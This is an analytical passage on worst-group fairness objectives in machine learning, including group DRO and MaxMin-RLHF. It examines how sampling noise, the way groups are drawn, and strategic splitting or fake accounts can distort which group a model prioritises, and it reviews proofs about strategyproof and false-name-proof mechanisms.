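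Unequal weights make this much worse. If the second group has weight w, the score is q^w, which can be well above zero even when q is tiny. With a weight of 1/10, a score of 0.5 requires only about one person in a thousand to have utility 1. With a weight of 1/100, the weight that population weighting gives each of B's groups in the two-constituency file, it requires fewer than one in 10^30. No survey could distinguish such a group from one where nobody has utility 1, for which the score is zero. Cousins shows that some weighted welfare functions need unboundedly large samples for this reason. This worst case doesn't arise when every group's utility is comfortably above zero, as in the 80% example, but it is a good reason to be careful with the geometric mean when some groups may be getting almost nothing.

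Choosing a model using noisy estimates adds another error, because the developer tends to select whatever happened to do well on the sample. Cousins trained classifiers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using power means of the losses of five racial groups and raising the exponent from 1 to 32. Results generally improved for the groups with the highest losses, on new data as well as on the training data. One of these groups, Native Americans, made up less than 1% of the data. But the gap between training and test results was large for small groups and tended to widen as the exponent rose, so the extra priority helped badly served people less than the training figures suggested.

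### Disparity measures have the same problem

The same bias affects audits that report how unequal the groups are rather than how badly off the worst one is. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. They spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a lower limit and 90%, tried several lower limits, and averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting. In one setting, every group's true accuracy was 90%, so there was no true disparity.

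They tested six measures:

- the gap between the best and worst groups
- the ratio of the best to the worst
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
- the variance across groups
- the generalized entropy index, an inequality measure from economics

All six overstated the true disparity, even when there was none, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. If every group's true accuracy is 90%, the order statistics used earlier give an average measured gap between the best and worst groups of about 2 percentage points with 5 groups and 13 points with 50.

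Lum and colleagues derive the exact bias in the measured variance across groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. B's 50 groups have a true variance of zero and a squared standard error of 0.0032, so they appear to differ with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. An auditor can subtract an estimate of this bias, as Lum and colleagues do in their corrected measure.

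The bootstrap, a common way to estimate an error margin, doesn't fix the uncorrected variance. It redraws each group's data many times from the original sample and records how much the result varies. Redrawing adds more sampling noise to what the sample already contains, so the whole interval moves further from the truth. In 1,000 simulated datasets where 100 groups were all equally accurate, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value, so an auditor who reported one would be confident of a disparity that didn't exist.

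Suppose a system serves people of every age and language equally well, and the records use 15 age bands and 40 languages. If the groups were all the same size, all six measures would tend to show more disparity by language than by age, but it would be wrong to conclude that language deserves attention first. Lum and colleagues add that the pattern can change when group sizes are uneven, because a few tiny age bands could produce more noise than 40 large language groups.

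### Welfare weights that nobody chose

Sampling error can also change which group benefits most from a model when the objective is a plain weighted average rather than the worst group's outcome. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups that must share one prediction model. A planner gives weight λ to the first group's error and 1 − λ to the second's, then fits the model to a sample from each group. Each λ would produce a known pair of errors with unlimited data, but a model fitted to limited data produces a different pair, which may be closer to what another λ would have given.

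The planner may not notice, because the change in the total is much smaller than the change for each group. The ideal model minimizes the weighted total, so a small departure from it hardly affects that total. The departure can still help one group and hurt the other, but those effects cancel when weighted. Fallah and colleagues show that the typical change in a group's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, while the loss in the total is inversely proportional to the sample size. Quadrupling both samples would therefore cut the loss in the total to about a quarter but only halve the typical change in each group's error.

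The distortion was measured in simulations by finding the weight λ whose ideal pair of errors was closest to the pair the fitted model achieved. Sampling error made this "effective" weight less extreme than the one the planner chose for the first group: it was higher when the chosen weight was low and lower when the chosen weight was high.

This is good evidence that limited data can alter a model's priorities in practice, but it doesn't show that the group with the smaller sample gains priority. The main results cover two groups and linear models, with an extension to related models such as logistic regression. A group's exposure to error depends largely on how much its members differ in the characteristics the model uses. If those characteristics vary in the same way in both groups, and the planner knows how they vary, unequal sample sizes raise both groups' expected error by the same amount.

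## Tracing where the pressure goes during training

The calculations so far derived one set of shares from one set of losses. Training repeats this thousands of times, and each update changes the losses that determine the next. Whether a small group's bad luck builds up or fades depends on how the algorithm draws examples and adjusts its weights.

### How group DRO moves weight between groups

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each of m groups, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step goes like this:

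1. Pick one group at random, with the same probability for every group, and pick one training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example, and multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

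An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Raising the weights gradually is steadier because one bad example can't redirect all the training.

Step 1 picks every group equally often, so the average pressure a group puts on the model is proportional to its weight. A constituency's share of the pressure is therefore the total weight of its groups.

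The published algorithm does not specify the starting weights. A common choice is to give all groups equal weight at the start, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) does. In the earlier example, where constituency A is one group and B is 50, A starts with a weight of 1/51 and B has 98% of the pressure before the model has seen any examples.

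If A is worse off, this head start fades, but it can do so slowly. Suppose A's loss stays at 0.20 and B's at 0.12. Each group is sampled once every 51 steps on average, so A's log-weight gains η × 0.08/51 per step relative to each of B's 50 groups. A has to gain ln 50, or about 3.9, to match their combined weight. With η = 0.01, that takes about 250,000 steps, which is 50 passes through 5,000 examples. If every batch contained all the groups, it would take about 4,900 steps. Fine-tuning a language model often involves only a few passes through the data, so the starting weights can matter for the whole run. If the two constituencies are equally well off, nothing in the algorithm removes B's head start.

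Starting each group at its share of the population fixes this. Apart from sampling noise, a group's weight is always proportional to its starting weight times e raised to a multiple of its accumulated loss. Fifty identical groups that each start at 1/100 therefore have the same total weight as one group that starts at 1/2.

Splitting still slows training down, because each group comes up less often. For convex losses (those with no false minimum to get stuck in), Sagawa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the algorithm's error after T steps that is proportional to m/√T, where m is the number of groups, times a factor that grows slowly with m. With 51 groups instead of 2, keeping the same bound takes at least 650 times as many steps. This is a worst-case guarantee for simpler models, so it doesn't predict how slowly a neural network will train.

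Dividing the data into finer groups did moderate harm in one experiment. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the original groups were the four combinations of hair color and sex. Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was then 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm used those four groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Some of the loss probably comes from using lipstick as a stand-in for sex. The training set was also large, at 162,770 pictures, so the experiment is a mild test of what happens when groups are tiny.

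### Scaling each update by group size

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also belongs to an unrelated training method.) They draw group g with probability N_g/N, where N_g is the number of comparisons the group supplied and N is the total. To compensate, they multiply both the loss used to update the group's weight and the change to the model by N/N_g.

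The effect on a group's log-weight is easy to work out. Suppose for now that every example in the group has the same loss L. In one step, the log-weight rises by ηL × N/N_g with probability N_g/N, and otherwise stays put. (Renormalizing shifts all the log-weights equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between groups.)

- The average rise is (N_g/N) × ηL × (N/N_g) = ηL, whatever the group's size.
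- The average squared rise is (N_g/N) × (ηL × N/N_g)² = η²L² × N/N_g.
- Subtracting the square of the average gives a variance of η²L² × (N/N_g − 1).

If losses vary within the group with variance σ², the variance of each step's growth rises by η²σ² × N/N_g. The log-weights of small and large groups therefore grow at the same average rate, but a small group's growth is much more erratic. Over T steps the average growth is ηLT, while the standard deviation grows only with √T. The last two columns of the table divide the standard deviation by the average growth, assuming losses are equal within each group.

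| Group's share of the data | N/N_g − 1 | Noise relative to growth, 10,000 steps | Noise relative to growth, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 32% | 3% |

The noise also doesn't cancel out completely, because the algorithm exponentiates it. An error that raises a log-weight adds more to the weight than an equally large error in the other direction takes away. Suppose constituency A is one group with half the data and constituency B is 50 groups with 1% each. Each constituency starts with half the weight, and every loss stays at 0.69, the value this method typically starts from. With η = 0.001, B's share of the weight averages about 56% after 10,000 steps. With a tenth of the step size and ten times as many steps, it averages 50.6%. So a developer can remove nearly all of this advantage by taking smaller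 steps. Real training should also correct some of it, since the model's loss on a group tends to fall when the group gets more weight.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from five countries, ranging from 309 questions for China to 712 for Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country compared with the same training without group weights. Weight moved toward groups 2 and 5, which the model already served worst before this stage. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, neither of which is among the smallest. The experiment therefore shows no sign that small groups capture the weight, but it could hardly have shown any, because the largest group was only 2.3 times the size of the smallest.

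The algorithm as printed omits the minus sign that appears in the paper's loss equation. Code that copies the algorithm literally would lower the weight of the groups that the model serves worst and train the model toward the answers people rejected.

### The error that more steps don't remove

Small steps average out the noise from the order in which examples arrive, but they don't reduce the error from having few examples. If a group has 50 raters, the algorithm returns to the same 50 however long it runs, and the group's log-weight grows with those raters' average loss instead of the group's true loss.

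Suppose everyone in A and B has a true loss of 20%, and the group in B with the highest estimated loss is at 33%, about what chance alone produces with 50 groups of 50. That group's log-weight rises by 0.13η relative to A's at every step. This multiplies the ratio of their weights by 3.7 when ηT reaches 10, and by about 440,000 when it reaches 100. Taking smaller steps for longer gives the same result with less variation, so the algorithm settles more reliably on the wrong group.

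Training on those 50 people lowers their loss, and the weight then moves to whichever group has the highest estimated loss. But half of B's groups start with estimates above the true loss, so A gets little weight until the model has brought those groups' training losses down to A's level.

### Inferring the groups from preferences

The records don't have to determine the groups. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts people by what they prefer. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, each of which predicts which of two answers a person will choose, and repeats two steps:

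1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it.

The second stage begins once the assignments settle. At each step, the algorithm computes the language model's average reward for every group, then updates the model only for the group with the lowest average.

This removes one route to fragmentation. If people in 50 districts want the same things, nothing in their preferences would lead the procedure to separate them, however many rows they occupy in the data. But the developer still chooses the number of groups. In the experiments with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, Chakraborty and colleagues set it to two, which matched the two kinds of simulated users they had built the data from. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all the users correctly.

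A developer doesn't know in advance how many kinds of real users there are. If the developer had asked for three groups, the procedure could have used the third only by splitting people who wanted the same things, based on chance differences in their choices. These groups would look more different than they are, because the procedure assigns each person to the group that best fits their choices. The groups' rewards also aren't directly comparable. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of the choices that its reward model predicts, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer therefore has to justify a common zero point before calling any group the worst off.

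The results favor the MaxMin method when the number of groups is right. GPT-4 compared answers from the trained models with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of simulated groups, the MaxMin model won 56% to 60% of comparisons when judged by the minority group's standards. A model trained on a single reward, with ten majority users for every minority user, won 45% or 46%. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the agreement across the three pairs is more convincing than any single result.

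### When a small group looks better served than it is

Noise can make a small group look worse off than it is, but a large network can make it look better off by memorizing its training examples. The group's training loss then falls to almost nothing while new members of the group fare badly. Group DRO raises weights according to training loss, so it puts almost no pressure on the network to improve on that group.

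Sagawa and colleagues showed this with ResNet50, an image network, in a 2020 paper. In the earlier waterbird task, the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds photographed against land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods.

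The remedy was stronger regularization, meaning any restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large parameters to 10,000 times its usual value or stopped training early.

| Waterbirds, accuracy on new pictures | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
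| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Regularization made ordinary training far worse for the smallest groups. When a model can't fit every example, ordinary training fits the rare ones poorly. Group DRO involves a tradeoff between groups only when the model can't fit them all.

Giving small groups a permanently higher weight was less reliable than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also tried sampling every group equally often, with no adjustment for loss. This came close to group DRO on the two image tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a group's weight once its loss has fallen, which limits how much weight a group gets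 merely for being small.

An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a low weight as evidence that a group is well served. Loss on held-out examples is a better guide, but a group with 56 training pictures will usually have few to hold out, so its estimate will again be noisy.

### A bonus for small groups rewards splitting

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy for the smallest group fell much further on new data than accuracy for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a bonus to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

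min over θ of max over g of [estimated loss of model θ on group g + C/√n_g]

Here n_g is the group's number of training examples, and C sets the size of the bonus. It works like an upper confidence bound, treating a small group as worse off than its data show. On the bird task, the bonus raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and barely changed the average.

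The gain depends on choosing C well. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5. On the bird task, C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which the developer sets aside for choosing such settings. C = 4 overcompensated, improving results for small groups at the expense of large ones. The validation data included extra pictures from the rare groups, which Sagawa and colleagues could add only because they had made the pictures themselves by pasting birds onto backgrounds. They warn that the choice of C would be noisier with ordinary validation data.

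This bonus directly rewards a constituency for splitting. At C = 2, a group of 1,000 people gets a bonus of 2/√1000, or 0.06. If it splits into ten groups of 100, each gets 2/√100, or 0.20. In general, splitting into k equal parts multiplies the bonus by √k. If training then evens out the adjusted losses, splitting into ten lowers the constituency's training loss by 0.14 relative to everyone else's.

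All ten groups get the bonus every time, whereas sampling noise favors only the groups that happened to draw dissatisfied raters. The bonus is meant to compensate for a model generalizing poorly from few examples, but if the ten groups are alike, the model learns about each of them from all 1,000 people, so the bonus doesn't correspond to any extra need. Because the formula counts only the people listed in a group, it gives 100 people with unusual needs the same bonus as 100 people split off from a much larger constituency with the same needs as theirs.

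### What newer methods do about noisy weights

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, change the weight update in four ways:

- They track a running average of each group's loss over recent batches, so that one odd batch has little effect.
- They divide this by the average for the groups in the current batch, so that high losses from early in training don't dominate.
- They use an update that can set a group's weight to exactly zero. The exponential update always leaves every group with some.
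- They turn the weights into multipliers on the training examples. A group whose weight is at or below the equal share has a multiplier of 1, and the multiplier rises with the excess up to a ceiling of between 10 and 30.

They tested the method on messages between patients and clinicians, where a model labels each passage with one of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Each code was a group, and some were rare. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the right labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right.

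| Llama model | Plain fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO did worse than plain fine-tuning on the three smaller models. STaR-DRO did better than plain fine-tuning on the three larger models and slightly worse on the smallest, although the paper's text reports that it improved this score on all four. It did improve all four on the finer labels within each code. The gains were about a point or two, and the tables give no error margins. Results for separate groups are more consistent. Across models from three families, held-out loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group.

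Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that STaR-DRO's advantage over standard group DRO on the 3-billion-parameter model came mainly from helping the frequent groups more. Average loss for frequent groups was 0.309 under STaR-DRO and 0.332 under standard group DRO, while average loss for rare groups was almost the same (0.285 and 0.286). Both methods improved on plain fine-tuning, which had losses of 0.358 for frequent groups and 0.313 for rare ones. Without the bounded multipliers, the F1 score fell below that of plain fine-tuning.

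The multipliers also limit how much weight a small group can gain by chance. When they all equal 1, the objective is the ordinary average over examples, so splitting a constituency has no effect. A single group with 1% of the data can get at most about 9% of the total weight if multipliers are capped at 10, and 23% if they are capped at 30, whereas a pure worst-case objective could give it all the weight. But several of a constituency's groups can gain weight at once, so the constituency as a whole could get more. The running average smooths only the noise between batches, so a group whose few examples are unrepresentative will look persistently hard, and the method will respond by giving it more weight. Overfitting also remains a problem, since Fodeh and colleagues got lower held-out losses in all nine groups with stronger regularization.

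Another approach, from Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, fills each batch in proportion to the group weights, so a group with 30% of the weight supplies 30% of the examples. They prove that this makes the model's updates less noisy than drawing examples at random and multiplying by N/N_g. If a group with 1% of the data held all the weight, the variance due to differences within the group would be about 100 times smaller.

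The experiments trained models under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. On a task with celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 28.3% with the multiplied updates. On bank fraud records the accuracies were close, at 46.3% and 44.9%. The privacy rules cap each example's influence, which can cancel the multiplication for small groups, so the lower sampling noise may explain only part of the gain.

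Drawing groups in proportion to their weights can also move the noise into the weight updates. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) samples this way and divides by the group's weight when it updates the weights. A group whose weight has fallen to 0.001 is then drawn about once in a thousand steps, with its loss multiplied by a thousand. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid this by regularly measuring the loss on the same fraction of every group, though for a small group that is still only a few people.

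Two methods from late 2026 hold the weights close to equal. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) has a parameter that limits how far they may move from 1/G, where G is the number of groups. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best weights under this penalty are proportional to

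(1/G) × e^(loss of group g / λ)

The advantage from equal starting weights can fade in ordinary group DRO, but here the factor 1/G is permanent. If A's loss is 20% and each of B's 50 groups has a loss of 12%, λ = 0.1 gives A only 4% of the weight, although A is worse off. If a developer replaces 1/G with each group's share of the population, A gets 69%.

With population shares, the penalty also limits the effect of noise well. If everyone's true loss is 20% and B's groups have 50 raters each, B's share of the weight at λ = 0.1 averages about 54%, whereas a pure worst-case objective would give B nearly all of it. But the same penalty also limits the weight of groups whose true loss is high. If one of B's groups, with 1% of the population, had a true loss of 50% while everyone else's was 20%, that group would get about 17% of the weight.

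## Judging who can gain by splitting on purpose

Splitting a group can shift priority unintentionally, but people who know how an objective works can also do it on purpose. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of methods that learn collective decisions from data, annotators become strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers. Under a worst-case objective, they can try to gain priority by changing their answers or the list of groups.

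### Who draws the groups, and what they know

Many people can influence the list of groups. The developer decides what a survey asks, and a regulator may require certain categories. A company that supplies ratings decides how finely to label them. Representatives of a constituency can ask for a category of their own. If a form lets users describe themselves in their own words, anyone can create a group.

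A constituency that wants priority usually has reason to split into many small groups, while a developer who wants to report a good worst-case score has reason to merge groups, because merging can raise the minimum score but never lower it. An auditor should therefore be as wary of a developer who says the list of groups is too long as of a constituency that wants to lengthen it.

People can gain more by splitting a group after the ratings arrive, because they can then search for the most favorable boundary between the new groups. Before that, they can exploit only noise and whatever they already know about the members.

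### Four ways to look worse off

Constituencies A and B again have 2,500 raters each, and the true loss is 20% in every group. A counts as one group, and B's representatives want one of B's groups to look worst.

They can split B at random into 50 groups of 50. The worst of these will have an estimated loss of about 33%, as calculated earlier. To do this, they need to control the categories but don't need to know the ratings. It is hard to prove that the split was deliberate, because every rating is genuine, the groups' estimates differ by about as much as chance predicts, and a survey form that asked for too much detail by accident would look the same.

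If whoever draws the groups can see the ratings first, they can try several splits and submit the most favorable one. With 20 irrelevant attributes that each divide B into 50 groups of 50, the worst group under the most favorable attribute will have an estimated loss of about 40% on average. If they can place individuals wherever they like, they can fill a group with 50 of B's roughly 500 dissatisfied raters and show a loss of 100%. Sorting everyone this way would give ten groups at 100% and forty at 0%, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 5.7 by chance. A careful cheat would sort only one group, which raises the standard deviation less, but would still have trouble stating a rule for who belongs in it.

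They can also invent members. If they create fifty fake accounts and answer "unhelpful" from each one, those accounts form a group with a loss of 100%, and B's total grows by only 2%. Fake members are less effective under a population-weighted average, where B would have to invent 2,500 people to raise its weight from a half to two thirds. The fake accounts may resemble one another in wording or timing, and they won't match an independent list of users.

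Finally, real members can pretend to be dissatisfied, and splitting means far fewer of them have to lie. If B is a single group, 500 of its 2,000 satisfied raters would have to lie to raise its estimated loss from 20% to 40%. If B is already split into 50 groups, ten liars in one group are enough to raise that group's estimated loss to 40%.

| Move | What B's representatives need | Worst group's estimated loss | The same group in a new random sample of B's users |
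|---|---|---|---|
| Random cut | Control of the categories | 33% | About 20% |
| Best of 20 cuts | The same, plus the ratings | 40% | About 20% |
| Sorting by rating | Freedom to place individuals | 100% | No rule for placing new users |
| Invented members | Cheap accounts | 100% | No such users |
| False reports, after a split | Ten cooperative members | 40% | 20% to 40%, depending on who joins in |

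A new sample exposes every move except false reports, since members who lied once can lie again. The developer could compare the ratings with something the raters don't control, such as outside judges' opinions of the same answers. A mismatch is weak evidence of lying, though, because honest members may have needs that outsiders don't notice.

Experiments suggest that coordination by a small minority is more effective under robust training. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, studied collectives whose members alter their own data so that a model learns to link a signal they choose with a label they choose. They measure a collective's "effective size" as its share of the total training weight:

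effective size = (average of weight × membership) / (average weight)

A collective's effective size is its share of the total weight across all examples. A collective with 1% of the data has an effective size of about 9% if its examples get ten times the weight of everyone else's. Small collectives succeeded more often under distributionally robust methods than under ordinary training, while large ones succeeded less often.

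The methods in these experiments raise the weight of examples that the model fits badly, without using a list of groups. A collective can therefore gain weight just by being hard to fit, so controlling the list doesn't entirely remove the problem. With one method, success also depended heavily on the collective's share of the validation data used to decide when to stop training. That share made almost no difference under ordinary training. The experiments show that extra weight gives a small minority real influence, although planting a signal is not the same as getting better service.

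### When the gain reaches the whole constituency

B gains from looking worst only if the developer's response helps B. Suppose the developer can make only one improvement, which would lower the loss of everyone in one constituency by 5 points, and gives it to the constituency that contains the worst-looking group. If neither side splits, each gets the improvement half the time and has an average loss of 17.5%. If B splits into 50 groups that all want the same thing, B gets it almost every time. B's average loss falls to about 15%, and A's rises to about 20%. The same improvement helps all of B's groups, so it doesn't matter which of them looks worst.

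Now suppose 49 of B's 50 groups want answers in the national language, while the other group, a single district, needs a regional language that the rest read poorly. The developer knows the true utilities and can choose between two systems.

| System | A | 49 groups of B | Dissenting group | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National language | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Regional language | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

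If B counts as one group, the lowest utility is 0.70 under the national language and 0.60 under the regional language, so maximin selects the national language. If B's groups count separately, the lowest utility under the national language falls to 0.40, and maximin selects the regional language, where it is still 0.60. The split lowers B's utility by 0.19 on average and A's by 0.05, while raising the dissenting district's by 0.22.

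The district really was worse off under the first system, so this is not capture. But it shows that the members of "B" can have different interests. The majority would want to keep the dissenters inside a larger group, while the dissenters would want a row of their own.

When noise decides which group looks worst, the majority is taking a gamble. Let g be what it gains if a like-minded group gets priority, h what it loses if a dissenting group does, and d the chance that B's worst-looking group is a dissenting one. If A gets priority, the majority neither gains nor loses. Without a split, B gets priority half the time and the developer serves its majority, so the majority expects g/2. With a split, it expects (1 − d)g − dh. Splitting pays the majority when

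d < g / (2(g + h))

If g and h are equal, d must be below 25%. If giving priority to a dissenting group would harm the majority three times as much as giving priority to a like-minded group would help it, d must be below 12.5%. Estimating d by counting dissenting groups can give too low a figure, because a group that the current system serves badly will look worst far more often than its share of the rows suggests.

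*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which several separate collectives try to influence one classifier. Its bounds on success depend on both the collectives' sizes and how well their goals align. Training can add another obstacle, because if a network memorizes the favored group's examples, the priority may not help even people with identical needs elsewhere in B.

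### When both sides split

If A also splits into 50 groups, B's advantage disappears, but the developer now makes decisions from much noisier numbers.

Suppose the developer first has to choose between two systems. Everyone's true loss is 20% under one and 23% under the other, and the estimates for the two systems have independent errors. If A and B are single groups, choosing the system with the smaller estimated worst-group loss picks the worse system in about 0.1% of surveys. With 100 groups of 50, the error rate is 18%, and if only B splits, it is about 20%.

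A second survey then decides who gets the 5-point improvement.

| Who splits | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Only B | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Both | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Each side does better by splitting, whatever the other does, but when both split, both end up worse off than if neither had. The damage is modest here because the second system is only slightly worse than the first. A larger difference would make each mistake more harmful, but it would also be easier to see.

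Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyze a starker version. (A "Sybil" is a false identity.) Players share a reward R in proportion to the number of identities they report, and each identity costs c. A player with x identities, facing y others, receives

Rx/(x + y) − cx

With a reward of R = 10, a cost of c = 0.1 per identity and three other identities, a player nets 2.4 by reporting one identity and 3.8 by reporting two. If there are four players and each chooses how many to report to maximize their own net reward, each reports 18 or 19 in equilibrium. The cost of the identities then uses up about three quarters of the reward, and each player keeps about 0.6 instead of 2.4. If identities are free and unlimited, there is no equilibrium, because a player always gains by adding one more.

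The fraction x/(x + y) is also a constituency's share of optimization pressure at p = 1 with equal group weights. Adding a row to a survey file may take almost no effort, so equal weights can lead to the same race. But the game leaves out noise and assumes that everything an identity receives goes to its owner, so it has no dissenting fragments.

### Proofs about false answers

Much of the formal work on manipulation is about whether a method is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model for the group with the lowest reward, is not strategyproof. Their example has two labelers, two possible answers and no noise.

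| Answer | Labeler 1, true utility | Labeler 1, reported utility | Labeler 2, true and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the lowest utility is 0.50 for a and 0.375 for b, so the method selects a. If labeler 1 pretends to get nothing from a, the lowest reported utility for a falls to zero and the method selects b. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, and labeler 2, who was honest, loses 0.125.

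This shows that a labeler can gain under maximin by feigning dissatisfaction. It doesn't cover splitting, because the set of labelers is fixed and each is a single agent with one set of preferences. The same limit applies to another of the paper's results, that a strategyproof method for k labelers can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. This large loss of welfare is a reason to consider weaker goals such as population-bounded manipulability, which ties a group's power to manipulate to its share of the population.

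Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that estimates each labeler's preferences and takes the median on every feature, which is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. An extreme report then has little more effect than a moderate one on the same side. But if the "labelers" were groups with one entry each, a constituency with 50 of the 51 entries would control every median, so a method that defends well against lying can still be vulnerable to splitting.

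*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a random dictatorship. For each question, the system picks a participant at random and answers as that person would want. Nobody gains by lying if the designer fixes the selection probabilities before seeing any reports. If those probabilities are proportional to population, splitting a constituency into identical parts also has no effect.

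Invented members would still help a group if the designer counted them when setting the probabilities. Ordinary training on human feedback has a similar weakness, since the makeup of the labeler pool implicitly sets the weights. A random dictatorship also gives no priority to the worst off, so it can allow the kind of harm that worst-case objectives are meant to prevent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, for instance when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

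### Proofs about false names

A method is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by posing as several. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) distinguishes this from strategyproofness in facility location, where people report their locations and a rule decides where to put something they all want nearby. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting a false location. Traditional elections can largely ignore the risk of one person casting several ballots because an authority enforces one vote per person, but online identities are easy to create.

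False-name-proofness can greatly reduce what honest players receive. For the reward game, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that the best false-name-proof rule pays each of n identities R/2^(n−1), so the total reward shrinks as identities multiply. A player who adds a second identity gets the same total as before, but four honest players receive only half of the reward between them, and ten receive less than 2%. A training objective can't copy this rule directly, because the shares of optimization pressure always add up to one.

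Another result concerns voting rules that are both strategyproof and false-name-proof and that treat all voters and all options alike. If such a rule also respects unanimous wishes, then either any single voter can get an option approved or any single voter can veto it. Either way, the number of people who agree makes no difference, so extra ballots are useless. Copies are equally useless under maximin when utilities are known exactly. Under both maximin and these voting rules, however, one person's false report can decide the outcome.

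These results cover invented members well, and also exact copies of a group where each copy counts as a new voter. They are of little use for analyzing a random split of real people, where nobody casts an extra ballot and the advantage comes from measuring the same people in smaller groups. The same limit applies to *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019), which studies when a false-name-proof rule can also avoid choosing a location that everyone would agree to improve.

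### Redrawing groups in facility location

Facility location with groups comes closer to the problem. In *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, Guo and Zhou (2026) place a facility on a line to keep the largest "group effect" small. In one version, a group's effect is its members' total distance from the facility multiplied by a weight. If the weight is one over the group's size, the effect is the members' average distance, and group DRO likewise uses an average.

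Their BALANCED rule works as follows:

1. For each possible location, count each group's members at or to the left of it, multiply by the group's weight, and keep the largest result.
2. Do the same for members to the right.
3. Choose the leftmost location where the left-hand number is at least as large as the right-hand one.

Guo and Zhou prove that the rule is strategyproof and that its largest group effect is never more than twice the best possible. They assume that group membership is public and nobody can misreport it, so the proof covers only lies about location. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) makes a similar assumption for classifiers, letting people alter their features at a cost but not change groups.

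Redrawing the groups can still move the facility from the median person's location to the leftmost person's, even if nobody moves or lies. The rule selects the median location when everyone is in one group and the leftmost when each person is a separate group with equal weight.

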